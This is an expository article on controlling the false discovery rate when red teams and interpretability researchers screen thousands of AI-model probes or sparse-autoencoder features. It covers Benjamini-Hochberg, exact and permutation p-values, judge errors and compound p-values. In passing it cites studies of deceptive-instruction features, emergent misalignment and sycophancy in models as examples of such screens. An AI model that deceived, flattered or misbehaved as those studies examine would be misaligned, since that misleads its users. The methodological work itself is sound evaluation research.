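# Controlling the false discovery rate when screening many model behaviours: the worst case for Benjamini-Hochberg and for other thresholding rules

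## What a screen of model behaviours tests and what the false discovery rate measures

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false alarms among the findings of many statistical tests run together. Geneticists took it up around 2000, when they began to compare thousands of genes in a single experiment. Teams that check AI models for faults may now run as many tests. A red team, which attacks a model to find its faults, may run thousands of probes. A probe is one tested behaviour of a model, with its prompts, its sampled answers and a rule for what counts as a failure. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models, may test thousands of features (patterns of internal activity that seem to track a concept) for a link with harmful behaviour. A model's answers vary from sample to sample, so a harmless probe can fail often enough by chance to look like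 a flaw.

Suppose that a team runs 2,000 probes and that 100 of them concern flaws the model really has. The team flags a probe if a result that bad would turn up at most 5% of the time on a harmless one. Its tests have 80% power, which means that they catch a real flaw four times out of five. On average the screen then comes out like this:

| | Not flagged | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless probes | 1,805 | 95 | 1,900 |
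| Real flaws | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 1,825 | 175 | 2,000 |

The 95 false alarms are 5% of 1,900, but they make up 54% of the flags. The team sees only the bottom row, so it cannot tell which flags are false. With fewer real flaws, a larger share of the flags would be false. *Type I error rate control for testing many hypotheses* (Roquain, 2010) gives the limiting case from genetics: if 10,000 genes with no real difference between two groups are tested at a cutoff of 0.1, they yield 1,000 discoveries on average, all false.

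Searches without any statistical test can do as badly. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) used automated investigators built on language models to find patterns in other models, such as the dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. The investigators used their own judgement to decide what counted as a discovery. The researchers then tried to replicate each discovery with 100 new queries, and estimated false discovery rates of roughly 0.4 to 0.95, depending on the method. They relied on replication because real models come without a list of their true behaviours.

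### Null hypotheses and p-values

For each probe, the team writes down a null hypothesis, which states that the probe shows no flaw and must be precise enough to test. In one example from Madras and colleagues, the null is that a model asked to summarise a famous novel goes over 100 words at most 20% of the time. A red team's null might be that the model complies with a certain kind of disguised request at most 5% of the time. The team flags a probe when it rejects the null. If the null is true, the flag is a false alarm.

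A p-value measures the evidence against a null. It is a number between 0 and 1 computed from the sampled answers, and smaller values are stronger evidence. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, calls a p-value valid if, when the null is true, the probability that it is at or below t is at most t, for every t between 0 and 1. Say the team draws 20 independent answers to the disguised request and counts 4 failures. A model with a failure rate of exactly 5% would produce 4 or more failures about 1.6% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.016.

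Validity limits how often harmless probes produce small p-values. The share of small p-values that come from harmless probes also depends on how many harmless probes there are and how often the tests detect real flaws. A p-value of 0.016 therefore doesn't mean there is a 1.6% chance that the probe is harmless, and a 5% cutoff could lead to a list that was 54% wrong.

Everything later depends on the p-values being valid, and they can be invalid for reasons that have little to do with the number of tests. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) studied audits that look for bias against combinations of identities, such as caste crossed with class. They built 150 synthetic datasets in which no two identities interacted, and tested 738 subgroups in each. The criterion that many audits use flagged 66 subgroups per dataset on average. It relies on a test for any effect of identity,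 and in these data each identity had an effect of its own. Correcting for 738 tests would not have solved the problem, because the p-values were not for a test of interaction.

### A share of errors, or any error at all

The team tests m hypotheses, of which m0 are true nulls, and π0 is the share m0/m. It rejects R hypotheses, of which V are true nulls. The false discovery proportion (FDP) of one screen is V/R, or zero if the team rejects nothing. In the table it is 95/175. The FDR is the expected value of the FDP, which is its average over many repetitions of the whole screen with fresh samples. The team chooses a level α, the highest FDR it will accept, and looks for a rule that keeps the FDR at or below α.

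Statisticians long aimed to control a stricter quantity, the familywise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false alarm (V ≥ 1). With 1,900 independent true nulls and a cutoff of 0.05, at least one false alarm is practically certain. The Bonferroni correction rejects only p-values at or below α/m. Each true null then has at most an α/m chance of a false alarm, so the expected number of false alarms is at most m0 × α/m, which is no more than α. The probability of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the expected number, so the familywise error rate is also at most α, whether or not the tests are independent.

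The Bonferroni correction makes the team miss more flaws. At level 0.1, the cutoff for 2,000 probes is 0.00005. If each test statistic follows a normal distribution and all the flaws are equally strong, a team that would catch each flaw 80% of the time at a cutoff of 0.05 would catch it about 8% of the time at the Bonferroni cutoff, and so would find on average about 8 of its 100 flaws.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed the FDR as a target for cases where a few errors do little harm. One of their examples is screening chemicals for drug development, where false leads add work to the next phase. A red team that passes its flags to human reviewers is in much the same situation. The FDR equals the familywise error rate when every null is true, because any rejection then makes the FDP equal to 1. Otherwise the FDR is at most the familywise error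 rate, so a rule that controls the familywise error rate also controls the FDR.

Benjamini called the older approach "panic control". In Stats + Stories' *The False Discovery Rate*, a podcast interview, he recalled that he and Hochberg submitted their false discovery rate paper in 1989 and needed three journals and almost five years to publish it. One reviewer objected to their simulations with 64 hypotheses, saying that nobody tests more than 20.

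Which error rate to control depends on how the list will be used. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recommends familywise control for confirmatory claims and FDR control for screening, where the list has to be reliable as a whole. These uses are not always clearly separate. Rahul and colleagues held the familywise rate at 5% in their audit, but they present the subgroups it flagged as candidates for closer scrutiny.

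### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The 1995 paper also supplied a rule that controls the FDR, now known as the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure. The recipe itself was older. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, trace it to Eklund in the 1960s and to Simes in 1986, who had both suggested it informally. What the 1995 paper added was the error rate and a proof that the recipe controls it. It runs as follows:

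1. Fix the level α before looking at the results.
2. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Give each rank k the critical value c_k = αk/m.
4. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most c_k.
5. Reject the k hypotheses with the smallest p-values. If no rank passes, reject nothing.

Here is the procedure on ten invented p-values at α = 0.1, so that c_k is simply 0.01 times k:

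| Rank k | p-value | c_k | At or below c_k? | Rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.02 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0.061 | 0.05 | no | no |
| 6 | 0.130 | 0.06 | no | no |
| 7 | 0.270 | 0.07 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.450 | 0.08 | no | no |
| 9 | 0.680 | 0.09 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.910 | 0.10 | no | no |

The largest rank that passes is 4, so BH rejects the four hypotheses with the smallest p-values. These include the third, even though its p-value of 0.034 is above its critical value of 0.03.

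If the team flags every p-value at or below t, it should expect at most mt false alarms, so with R flags on the list, mt/R is a rough and somewhat cautious estimate of the FDP. Benjamini and Hochberg show that their procedure picks the longest list for which this estimate is at or below α. A list of three would have an estimate of 10 × 0.034/3 = 0.113, which is too high. Adding a fourth flag lengthens the list but barely raises the cutoff, so the estimate drops to 10 × 0.038/4 = 0.095. Adding a fifth would raise the estimate to 0.122.

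Rules that use the largest rank that passes are called step-up rules. The name is confusing because the search can start at the largest p-value and work down, and the 1995 paper calls BH a step-down procedure. Benjamini and Yekutieli explain that "step-up" refers to the test statistics, because the search begins with the weakest evidence and moves up to stronger evidence. In the usage that is now standard, a step-down rule starts from the smallest p-value and stops at the first one above its critical value. On these ten values, it would stop at rank 3 and reject two hypotheses.

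Using BH instead of Bonferroni can change what a study reports. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed 15 comparisons from a trial of heart-attack treatments. At level 0.05, Bonferroni rejected three nulls and BH rejected four. The fourth concerned mortality and had a p-value of 0.0095. The gap is larger on the 2,000 probes. Under the same assumptions as before, and with independent tests, the BH cutoff at level 0.1 comes out near 0.0019, and BH finds about 34 of the 100 flaws, along with three or four false alarms.

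The rule requires fixing the level α in advance. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) describes a scientist who tests 100 hypotheses, gets two rejections at α = 0.05, finds that too few and raises α to 0.1. The longer list has no FDR guarantee at 0.1, because the scientist chose that level after seeing the p-values.

### What the rate leaves out

The FDR does not count missed flaws, so a rule that never flags anything has an FDR of zero. An unflagged probe therefore does not show that the model is safe; as Hemerik puts it, when a test does not reject, "we simply do not make a claim at all." When failures are rare, observing none is weak evidence of safety. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers 520 prompts and two possible failure rates, one in 1,000 and one in 2,000. A model with the higher rate would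 produce no failures 59% of the time and one with the lower rate 77% of the time, so a result with no failures barely distinguishes them. If the rates were one in 100 and one in 200, the same result would shift the odds towards the safer model by a factor of about 14. Missed flaws are even harder to measure when nobody can list the flaws in advance. Madras and colleagues regard power as ill-defined in that setting and count true discoveries instead.

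The false discovery rate doesn't account for severity either, because every flag has the same weight. If a list has 95 correct flags about a rude tone and 5 false flags about weapons, its FDP is 5%, even though every flag about weapons is wrong.

The FDR is an average over repetitions of the screen, and the team has run it only once. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of the preferences of language models, applies BH at 0.05 to many tests of each model and interprets the guarantee to mean that, when BH returns k findings, no more than about 5% of them are expected to be false. This common interpretation is too strong, because the average includes repetitions in which BH flags nothing, where the false proportion counts as zero. If a model has no flaws, BH at 0.05 will usually return an empty list, but whenever it returns any findings, all of them are false.

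Correlation between tests makes this worse. The lecture notes *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* take the extreme case in which all m tests are copies of one another and all the nulls are true. The FDR is exactly α, but any false rejection means that all m nulls are falsely rejected. With 2,000 such probes and α = 0.1, one screen in ten would produce 2,000 false alarms and the rest would produce none. Milder versions occur in practice. Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, simulated data with 10,000 features, correlated as in real molecular data and with no real effects. BH at 5% controlled the FDR, reporting nothing in over 95% of the datasets, but in some of the others it reported up to a fifth of all the features.

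*Confidence envelopes for the false discoveries with heterogeneous data* (2026) therefore favours limiting the probability that the FDP exceeds a chosen bound. A team can report such a bound next to its list.

### Flaws of unknown number and strength

A team that starts a screen does not know how many flaws the model has, how strong they are or how the test results depend on one another. A configuration specifies all of this by fixing which nulls are true and the joint distribution of the p-values. A rule's FDR can differ between configurations, so a guarantee is useful only if it covers every configuration that the team cannot rule out. *On the false discovery rate and an asymptotically optimal rejection curve* (2009) uses the standard term, least favourable configuration, for one under which a given rule has its largest FDR. Once the team has found this configuration, it is the only one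 they need to check, because a rule that keeps the FDR at or below the target level there does so under all the others.

BH is an unusually easy case. If the p-values are independent and valid, its FDR is at most απ0, and *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* (2025) stresses that this requires no assumption about the p-values of the real flaws. If the p-values of the true nulls are also exactly uniform (each falls at or below t with probability t), the FDR equals απ0. In the example of 2,000 probes, with the fairly weak flaws assumed so far, BH at level 0.1 raises about 3.6 false alarms among 37.6 flags. If every flaw instead had a p-value of zero, BH would find all 100, with about 10.5 false alarms among 110.5 flags. Both ratios are about 0.095, which is 0.1 × 0.95. Stronger flaws add true discoveries to the list, which lowers the proportion of false alarms, but a longer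 list also raises the p-value cutoff, which adds false alarms. Under BH the two effects cancel. For a given number of true nulls, no strength of flaw is therefore worse than any other, and *Exact calculations for false discovery proportion with application to least favorable configurations* (2010) counts every configuration as least favourable.

The cancellation depends on the critical values being exactly αk/m, and teams have good reasons to change them. Since π0 is below 1, BH's false discovery rate is below the permitted level, so a team may want to estimate π0 from the data and raise the critical values accordingly. It may also drop flags that look like duplicates, or let an agent decide which behaviour to test next. Each of these changes creates a new rule that the 1995 theorem doesn't cover, so the bound proved for BH may not hold and the worst case may be different.

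Statisticians had shown that the FDR is largest when the real effects are as strong as possible, for step-up rules and, under extra conditions, for step-down rules. Blanchard, Dickhaus and colleagues (2011), in *On least favorable configurations for step-up-down tests*, proved that this does not always hold for the rules in between, which start at some middle rank and move up or down from there.

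## Turning probes and interpretability features into valid p-values

The bound for BH holds for flaws of any strength, but it requires a valid p-value from every true null, including at cutoffs far below the usual 0.05. With 2,000 hypotheses and α = 0.05, the first BH critical value is 0.05/2,000 = 0.000025, so a harmless probe's p-value must have at most a 1 in 40,000 chance of falling that low. A small mistake in a test's assumptions can make this a hundred times more common.

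### An exact test for a probe

The team chooses a tolerated failure rate r for the probe, the highest rate at which it would still call the behaviour harmless. The null hypothesis is that the model's true failure rate is at most r. The team then draws n independent answers and counts x failures. If the true rate were r, the probability of exactly j failures would be C(n, j) × r^j × (1 − r)^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of n. The p-value is the sum of these probabilities from j = x to j = n. A model with a rate below r is no more likely to produce x or more failures, so the p-value is valid for every rate the null allows.

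The table below gives the p-values for 50 answers per probe and a tolerated rate of 1%. The last column shows how many of the 2,000 probes must have at least the number of failures in that row before BH at level 0.05 flags them.

| Failures in 50 answers | p-value | Probes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.014 | 553 |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 64 |
| 5 | 0.00015 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.000011 | 1 |

Three failures are six times the tolerated rate, and a team that tested only this probe would reject the null at 0.05. In a screen of 2,000 probes, a probe needs six failures for its null to be rejected if no other null is. A model with a true failure rate of 10% reaches six in only 38% of screens. With 200 answers per probe, the requirement rises to 11 failures, and the same model meets it 99% of the time.

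The exact calculation matters because the common normal approximation is inaccurate here. It gives three failures out of 50 a p-value of 0.0002 and four a p-value of 0.0000003, so the p-value for four failures would easily fall below the first BH critical value. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper, argues against such approximations for any evaluation with fewer than a few hundred datapoints.

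Exact p-values from counts are conservative. A harmless probe with a true rate of exactly 1% needs at least three failures to get a p-value below 0.05, which happens 1.4% of the time instead of 5%. BH then has a false discovery rate below απ0 and misses some flaws it could have found. Replacing each p-value with a uniform random draw between it and the next smaller possible value makes it exactly uniform, as Madras and colleagues point out, but some flags then depend on chance.

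For some behaviours a team may tolerate no failures. A single genuine failure then refutes the null, so the team only has to determine whether an observed failure is genuine.

### What a clean probe shows

A probe with no failures in 50 answers is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 5.8%. Kaur's paper of July 2026 calculates how much evidence such clean results provide, and argues that critics of safety benchmarks have gone too far. A model that fails on one prompt in a hundred has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 prompts without a failure, and seven of the eight evaluation suites in Kaur's audit have at least that many prompts. For a model that fails on one prompt in a thousand, the same standard requires 2,995 prompts, but the largest suite has 2,100. For very rare failures, even a much larger suite provides little evidence. If a failure rate is below about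 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result on 100,000 prompts cannot halve the odds of that rate against a rate half as high.

Comparing two models takes more data than bounding the failure rate of one. Kaur estimates that a team needs about 3,700 prompts per model to detect a drop from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power. The eight suites have between 15% and 59% power for this comparison.

These results depend on failure rates that Kaur assumes and on trials that are close to independent. They also apply only to the kind of prompts tested. Kaur compared two public attack benchmarks with 9,089 real, ordinary user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Kaur did not compare the benchmarks with real attacks, which they may resemble more closely. A p-value likewise applies only to the population of prompts from which the probe draws.

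A team can strengthen a clean result without running more prompts. Kaur considers an attack campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign of this kind is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at a failure rate of one in a thousand. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns would be weaker evidence than that one. These percentages are invented, and a team would have to measure its own, starting with a reference model known to have the flaw. Kaur found that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their procedure detects the flaw.

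### A permutation test for a feature

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of many thousands of features, of which only a few are active at once. A feature has no failures to count. The usual question is whether its activity differs between two sets of prompts, such as requests with and without an instruction to deceive. Activations are mostly zero with occasional large values, so standard formulas for the difference of two means are unreliable. A permutation test avoids them:

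1. Reduce each prompt to one number for the feature, such as its mean activation over the tokens (the word pieces the model reads).
2. Compute the difference between the means of the two sets.
3. Shuffle the set labels among the prompts and compute the difference again. Repeat this K times.
4. Count the shuffles whose difference is at least as large as the real one in absolute value, add 1, and divide by K + 1.

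If the labels are unrelated to the feature, the real labelling is equivalent to one more random shuffle, and its difference is equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1 differences. The p-value is therefore valid whatever the distribution of the activations. The added 1 counts the real labelling, and without it the p-value could be zero.

With K shuffles, the p-value cannot be smaller than 1/(K + 1). In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, for example, Nadaf (2026) describes a p-value of 0.0001 as the floor of a test with 10,000 permutations, not an estimate. With 32,768 features and α = 0.05, a lone feature would need at least 655,359 shuffles to reach the first BH critical value. With 9,999 shuffles, BH can flag nothing unless at least 66 features reach the floor. More shuffles take little extra computation, since the team can apply each one to all features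 at once.

To compare two models, the team needs features that mean the same thing in both, such as those from one autoencoder applied to both. If the models read the same prompts, each prompt gives a pair of values, and the team randomly swaps the values within each pair. Statisticians call this a sign-flip test because a swap reverses the sign of the difference.

Tests on features are usually two-sided, which is why step 4 uses absolute values. Fine-tuning can strengthen a feature linked to deception or weaken one linked to refusal, and the team seldom knows in advance which to expect. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) also ranks features by the absolute change in their average activation between truthful and deceptive instructions. A team that looks at the direction of a change and then runs a one-sided test in that direction gets a p-value about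 half as large as it should be. Tests on probes are one-sided, because a failure rate below the tolerated rate is not a flaw.

When a team only wants to know whether any feature differs, it can compare the largest observed difference with the largest difference in each shuffle, as *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) does. This controls the familywise error rate. The choice of statistic also matters. In that study, dividing each difference by the feature's standard deviation made the results look larger under random labels than under the real ones.

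### Prompts and documents as the unit

The shuffle has to move whole prompts or documents, because the tokens within a text are alike. Suppose that a feature tracks cooking, and that three documents out of 100 are about cooking. If the team splits the documents at random into two sets of 50, all three end up in the same set 24% of the time. When that happens, shuffling documents gives a p-value of about 0.24, because the shuffles put all three in one set equally often. Shuffling tokens instead scatters the cooking words over both sets, so it almost never produces a difference as large as the observed one, and the p-value is close to zero.

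The right unit to shuffle depends on the claim. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares two methods of training autoencoders, so it shuffles whole training runs, 13 per method.

The same problem affects probes when a team samples several answers to each prompt. Suppose that 1% of the prompts in a probe's population always make the model fail, the rest never do, and the team tolerates a 1% failure rate. If the team draws ten prompts and samples five answers to each, it has a 9.6% chance of drawing at least one bad prompt. If it does, it counts at least five failures in 50 answers, and the binomial test gives a p-value of 0.00015 or less. In a screen of 2,000 such harmless probes, BH at level 0.05 would flag about 190. The team could avoid this by drawing 50 different prompts and sampling one answer to each.

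Published evaluations often have this structure. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Gemini models, tested 8,830 responses as if they were independent, although they came from 350 prompts. By its own later estimate, the responses carried as much information as about 1,716 independent ones, so its confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. The main effects were still significant when tested at the level of prompts. Kaur gives an older example, the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts, with five answers sampled per prompt. These figures give an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts with a harmful case. They can't be used to estimate the share of answers that were harmful, which is what a user would encounter.

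The usual correction divides the number of answers by the design effect, 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 answers count as about 526. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which make a similar adjustment from the data. Both methods correct the variance, so they improve intervals but do not give exact probabilities in the far tail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* also reports that intervals based on clustered standard errors can fail.

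A permutation or sign-flip test over prompts avoids the approximation, but it needs enough prompts. Nadaf uses the prompt as the unit of inference and samples 50 answers to each of eight standard questions. With eight questions, a two-sided sign-flip test cannot give a p-value below 2/256, or about 0.008, however many answers the team samples. Attack campaigns are an extreme case, because an expert who sends a hundred messages and adapts each one to the last reply has run one trial in Kaur's terms.

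### An automated judge with errors of its own

In a large screen, another language model, called the judge, usually decides which answers are failures. Let TPR be the share of real failures that it marks as failures, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it marks as failures. If the true failure rate is r, the judge reports a rate of FPR + (TPR − FPR) × r. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 3%, the judge overstates every failure rate below 23%.

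With these error rates, a judge would report a 3.87% failure rate for a probe whose true rate is the tolerated 1%. About 31% of such probes would show three or more failures in 50 answers, or roughly 610 in a screen of 2,000. BH at level 0.05 flags probes with three failures once at least 553 probes have three or more, so it would flag about 610 harmless probes.

If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can replace the tolerated rate with the reported rate in the binomial test. A single probe then needs ten reported failures instead of six. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) make this substitution in *Noisy but Valid* and estimate both error rates from a small set of human-labelled answers. They widen the test's margin to allow for uncertainty in these estimates. Their test is meant to certify that a model's failure rate is below a limit, so a screen for flaws would have to reverse its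 direction. The test's cutoff also comes from a normal distribution, which is a weak basis for p-values near 0.000025.

It takes many human labels to measure a low FPR well. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) checked a classifier on 94 negative cases and found three errors, which gives an FPR of 3.2% with an exact 95% interval from below 1% to about 9%. The paper also estimated true rates from reported ones, and had to set the estimate to zero whenever the reported rate was below 3.2%. A screen with a tolerated rate of 1% works in this range. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of a further risk when many estimates share one set of calibration labels. If the labels give an FPR that is too low, the p-values of all 2,000 probes are too small at once.

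The judge's error rates can also differ between probes. Suppose the FPR is zero on half of them and 6% on the other half. The average is still 3%, but harmless probes produce ten or more reported failures nearly 50 times as often as the corrected test assumes. The team should therefore measure the FPR separately for each kind of behaviour, rather than only on a general sample of answers.

It is often simpler to have people read every answer that the judge marks as a failure, and to count only those they confirm. If the human readers are right, the count can't exceed the true number of failures, so the ordinary binomial p-value is valid again whatever the judge's FPR. In the example they would read about 3,900 answers out of 100,000. Failures that the judge misses remain uncounted, which can greatly reduce power but doesn't affect validity. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents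 that handle transactions, the judge caught about a fifth of the defects. On one set of conversations it reported none, so the true rate could not be recovered from its reports.

### Hypotheses chosen on the data that test them

A p-value is also invalid if the team chose the hypothesis using the same data it uses for the test. Say a red team tries 100 wordings of a harmless request, samples 50 answers to each and reports only the worst wording. If the true failure rate is 1% for every wording, the worst one has three or more failures 75% of the time. A binomial test that ignores the other 99 wordings then gives a p-value of 0.014 or less.

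The remedy is to choose hypotheses on one part of the data and test them on another, which statisticians call sample splitting. A team that studies a model's behaviour can draw new answers for the test. The basic design in the experiments of Madras and colleagues uses half of the queries to find hypotheses and the other half to test them. The same split works when an agent proposes the hypotheses, provided that it never sees the test half. Studies of features often have to divide a fixed collection of texts. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used 60% of 1,200 text sequences to train the autoencoders, 20% to select features and 20% to judge them. The split needs to keep all the text from a document in the same part, for the same reason that the shuffle keeps documents whole.

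Splitting the data leaves less for each test, but it can also reduce the number of tests. Once the team has used the first half to choose its hypotheses, m in the BH procedure is the number chosen, however many candidates the team looked at. That study tested 150 features per model layer out of more than 6,000. With m = 150 and α = 0.05, the first critical value is 0.00033, about 40 times the value for 6,144 features.

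### Published screens

Few published screens of features or behaviours correct for the number of tests. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, criticises interpretability research for having no principled way to make this correction and relying on manual inspection and arbitrary thresholds.

The screen by Madras and colleagues covers five tasks, two on text and three on images. They applied a variant of BH that is valid under any dependence between tests, at a target level of 0.1. This lowered the automated investigators' false discovery rates to about 0.1, but the investigators lost 36% of their true discoveries on average. On some tasks the estimated rate stayed above 0.1. The researchers suspect that some of the hypotheses, which language models had written in plain words, were too imprecise to test.

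Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, screened features in four pairs of language models and autoencoders. They used 7,063 prompts to select features for eleven tasks, applying BH within each task, and kept 1,755 prompts for evaluation. This controls the FDR of each task's list, but the guarantee does not extend to the pooled list. With eleven independent tasks and no real features, BH at 0.05 within each task can produce at least one false flag 43% of the time.

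Their main finding is that a correctly rejected null shows a real association between a feature and the output, but the feature may still be useless for steering the model. In one example, which they picked afterwards, a model completes a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. The screen selected 39 features for this task. Switching off the top-ranked feature hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Across the four pairs, predictions based on how a feature's activity varies with the output got the direction of such changes right in only 17% to 35% of cases. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change inside the model, were right in 91% to 97%.

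Enkhbayar's own screen for features linked to the sentiment of film reviews uses knockoffs instead of p-values. Knockoffs are synthetic copies of the features that keep their correlations but have no link to the labels. A regression then scores each feature and its copy. A true null is as likely to score above its copy by a given margin as below it by the same margin, so the number of features that score well below their copies estimates the number of false discoveries among those that score well above. Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active of 32,768 features and tested them on 4,096 sentences. The method selected 129 features at level 0.1.

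The guarantee requires copies with the right joint distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, but some of the features are active in only about 5% of the sentences, so the guarantee is doubtful here. The paper also treats the 383 features it did not select as noise, although failing to reject a null hypothesis does not show that it is true.

### P-values that are valid only on average

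With few prompts per test, even a valid p-value may be too coarse. Suppose a team compares an old and a new model on 2,000 probes, using four prompts per model for each probe. Eight prompts can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, so a one-sided permutation test can't give a p-value below 1/70, or about 0.014. BH at 0.05 would flag nothing unless at least 572 probes had that minimum p-value.

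Barber and Samworth (2025), in *False discovery rate control with compound p-values*, study a way around this. The method compares each probe's difference with the shuffled differences of all 2,000 probes together. The resulting compound p-values are valid only on average, meaning that for every t, the sum over the true nulls of the probability that p_i ≤ t is at most mt. The probability for a single null may exceed t as long as the sum stays within this bound. Using compound p-values can increase power considerably. For each of 1,025 online articles, with a median of eight headlines each, Barber and Samworth tested whether a numeral in the headline raised the click rate. BH at level 0.2 rejected no nulls with ordinary permutation p-values and 11 with compound ones.

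Compound p-values weaken the bound for BH. If they are independent, Barber and Samworth prove that the FDR of BH is at most 1.93α, and they construct an example in which it reaches 7α/6. At α = 0.05, the worst case lies between 5.8% and 9.7%. A team that wants a guarantee of 5% can run BH at level 0.026. If all the nulls are true, the FDR is at most α + 2α², which is 5.5% at α = 0.05.

*False Discovery Rate Adjustments for Average Significance Level Controlling Tests* (Armstrong, 2022) gives an example of how the excess arises. All the nulls are true, and one of them uses the whole allowance for p-values at or below α/m. Its p-value falls there with probability α, compared with α/m for an ordinary p-value, so this null alone causes BH to make a false rejection with probability α. A second null has p-values just below 2α/m, and BH rejects when two p-values are that small. Together the two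 nulls add α²/4 to the FDR, which therefore exceeds α.

Independence matters more for compound p-values than for ordinary ones. Barber and Samworth show that the FDR can reach three eighths of α(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m) even under a form of positive dependence that is harmless for ordinary p-values. For m = 2,000 and α = 0.05, that is about 15%. *Compound p-values for competition-based testing* (2026) adds an argument by Deng and Fu that compound p-values typically lack even this form of dependence. Pooled shuffles are safe when each probe has its own prompts, because the p-values are then independent given the pooled data. Autoencoder features are all computed from the same prompts, so the 1.93α bound does not cover them, and running more shuffles is the better option. Armstrong is more optimistic about large screens and proves that BH still controls the FDR at level α in the limit of many weakly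 dependent tests.

A judge whose false positive rate (FPR) is right only on average across probes can still produce p-values that are not valid on average. Average validity requires that the probability of a p-value falling below a small threshold, averaged over the probes, be no greater than that threshold. With an FPR of zero on half of the probes and 6% on the rest, the average probability of ten reported failures was nearly 50 times too high.

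Compound p-values also limit what a team can gain from knowing that some flaws are real. With ordinary p-values, the expected number of false alarms at a cutoff t is at most m0 × t. With compound p-values, the bound is m × t, however few of the nulls are true. Armstrong shows that rules that estimate π0 and raise their cutoffs to match can exceed the target level with these p-values, even in very large screens.

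## The worst case for step-up rules when the tests are independent

Replacing the BH critical values αk/m with other cutoffs c_1 ≤ ... ≤ c_m may change whether the FDR is highest when the flaws are obvious, undetectable or a mixture of the two. When the tests are independent, one short formula gives the FDR of every step-up rule, and we can use it to find the worst case for most choices of cutoffs.

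Independence here means that the p-value of each true null is independent of all the other p-values. The p-values of the real flaws may depend on one another in any way, so twenty probes can all detect the same flaw without violating this condition. Probes with their own prompts meet the condition, but autoencoder features do not, because they share prompts.

### Setting one p-value to zero

For a true null i, let R_i be the number of rejections the rule would make if p_i were zero and every other p-value stayed the same. R_i does not depend on p_i, and it is at least 1 because zero is below every critical value. Let c(R_i) be the critical value at rank R_i. The rule rejects null i exactly when p_i ≤ c(R_i), and in that case it makes R_i rejections in total.

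In the earlier example, with ten p-values, α = 0.1 and critical values 0.01k, BH rejected four hypotheses, and the fifth had a p-value of 0.061. If that p-value were zero, the sorted list would begin 0, 0.002, 0.009, 0.034, 0.038, 0.130. Rank 5 would pass, because 0.038 is below 0.05, and no later rank would. So R_i is 5 for the fifth hypothesis, and BH would have rejected it at any p-value up to 0.05. For the third hypothesis, whose p-value is 0.034, the same steps give R_i = 4 and a cutoff of 0.04, so BH rejects it.

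To see why this always works, suppose p_i ≤ c(R_i). Changing p_i to zero does not alter the number of p-values at or below c(R_i), so rank R_i also passes with the real p-values, and the rule makes at least R_i rejections. It cannot make more, because lowering a p-value never reduces the number of rejections. Hence R = R_i, and the rule rejects null i. Conversely, suppose the rule rejects null i. Then p_i ≤ c(R), and since R is at most R_i, p_i ≤ c(R_i).

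The FDP is the number of rejected true nulls divided by R. Each true null therefore adds 1/R_i to the FDP if p_i ≤ c(R_i), and nothing otherwise. Now hold all the other p-values fixed. This fixes R_i, and a uniform p_i falls at or below c(R_i) with probability c(R_i), so null i adds c(R_i)/R_i on average. Averaging over the other p-values and summing over the true nulls gives the leave-one-out identity:

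FDR = Σ E[c(R_i)/R_i], where the sum runs over the true nulls i.

Benjamini and Yekutieli derived this identity for general step-up rules in 2001, using a longer argument that counts events. Ferreira and Zwinderman (2006), in *On the Benjamini-Hochberg Method*, shortened the argument for BH by removing one true null and counting the rejections among the rest. Roquain instead sets that null's p-value to zero, as above. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) gives another self-contained proof for BH, suitable for readers who know probability but not multiple testing.

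### Why every configuration is equally bad for BH

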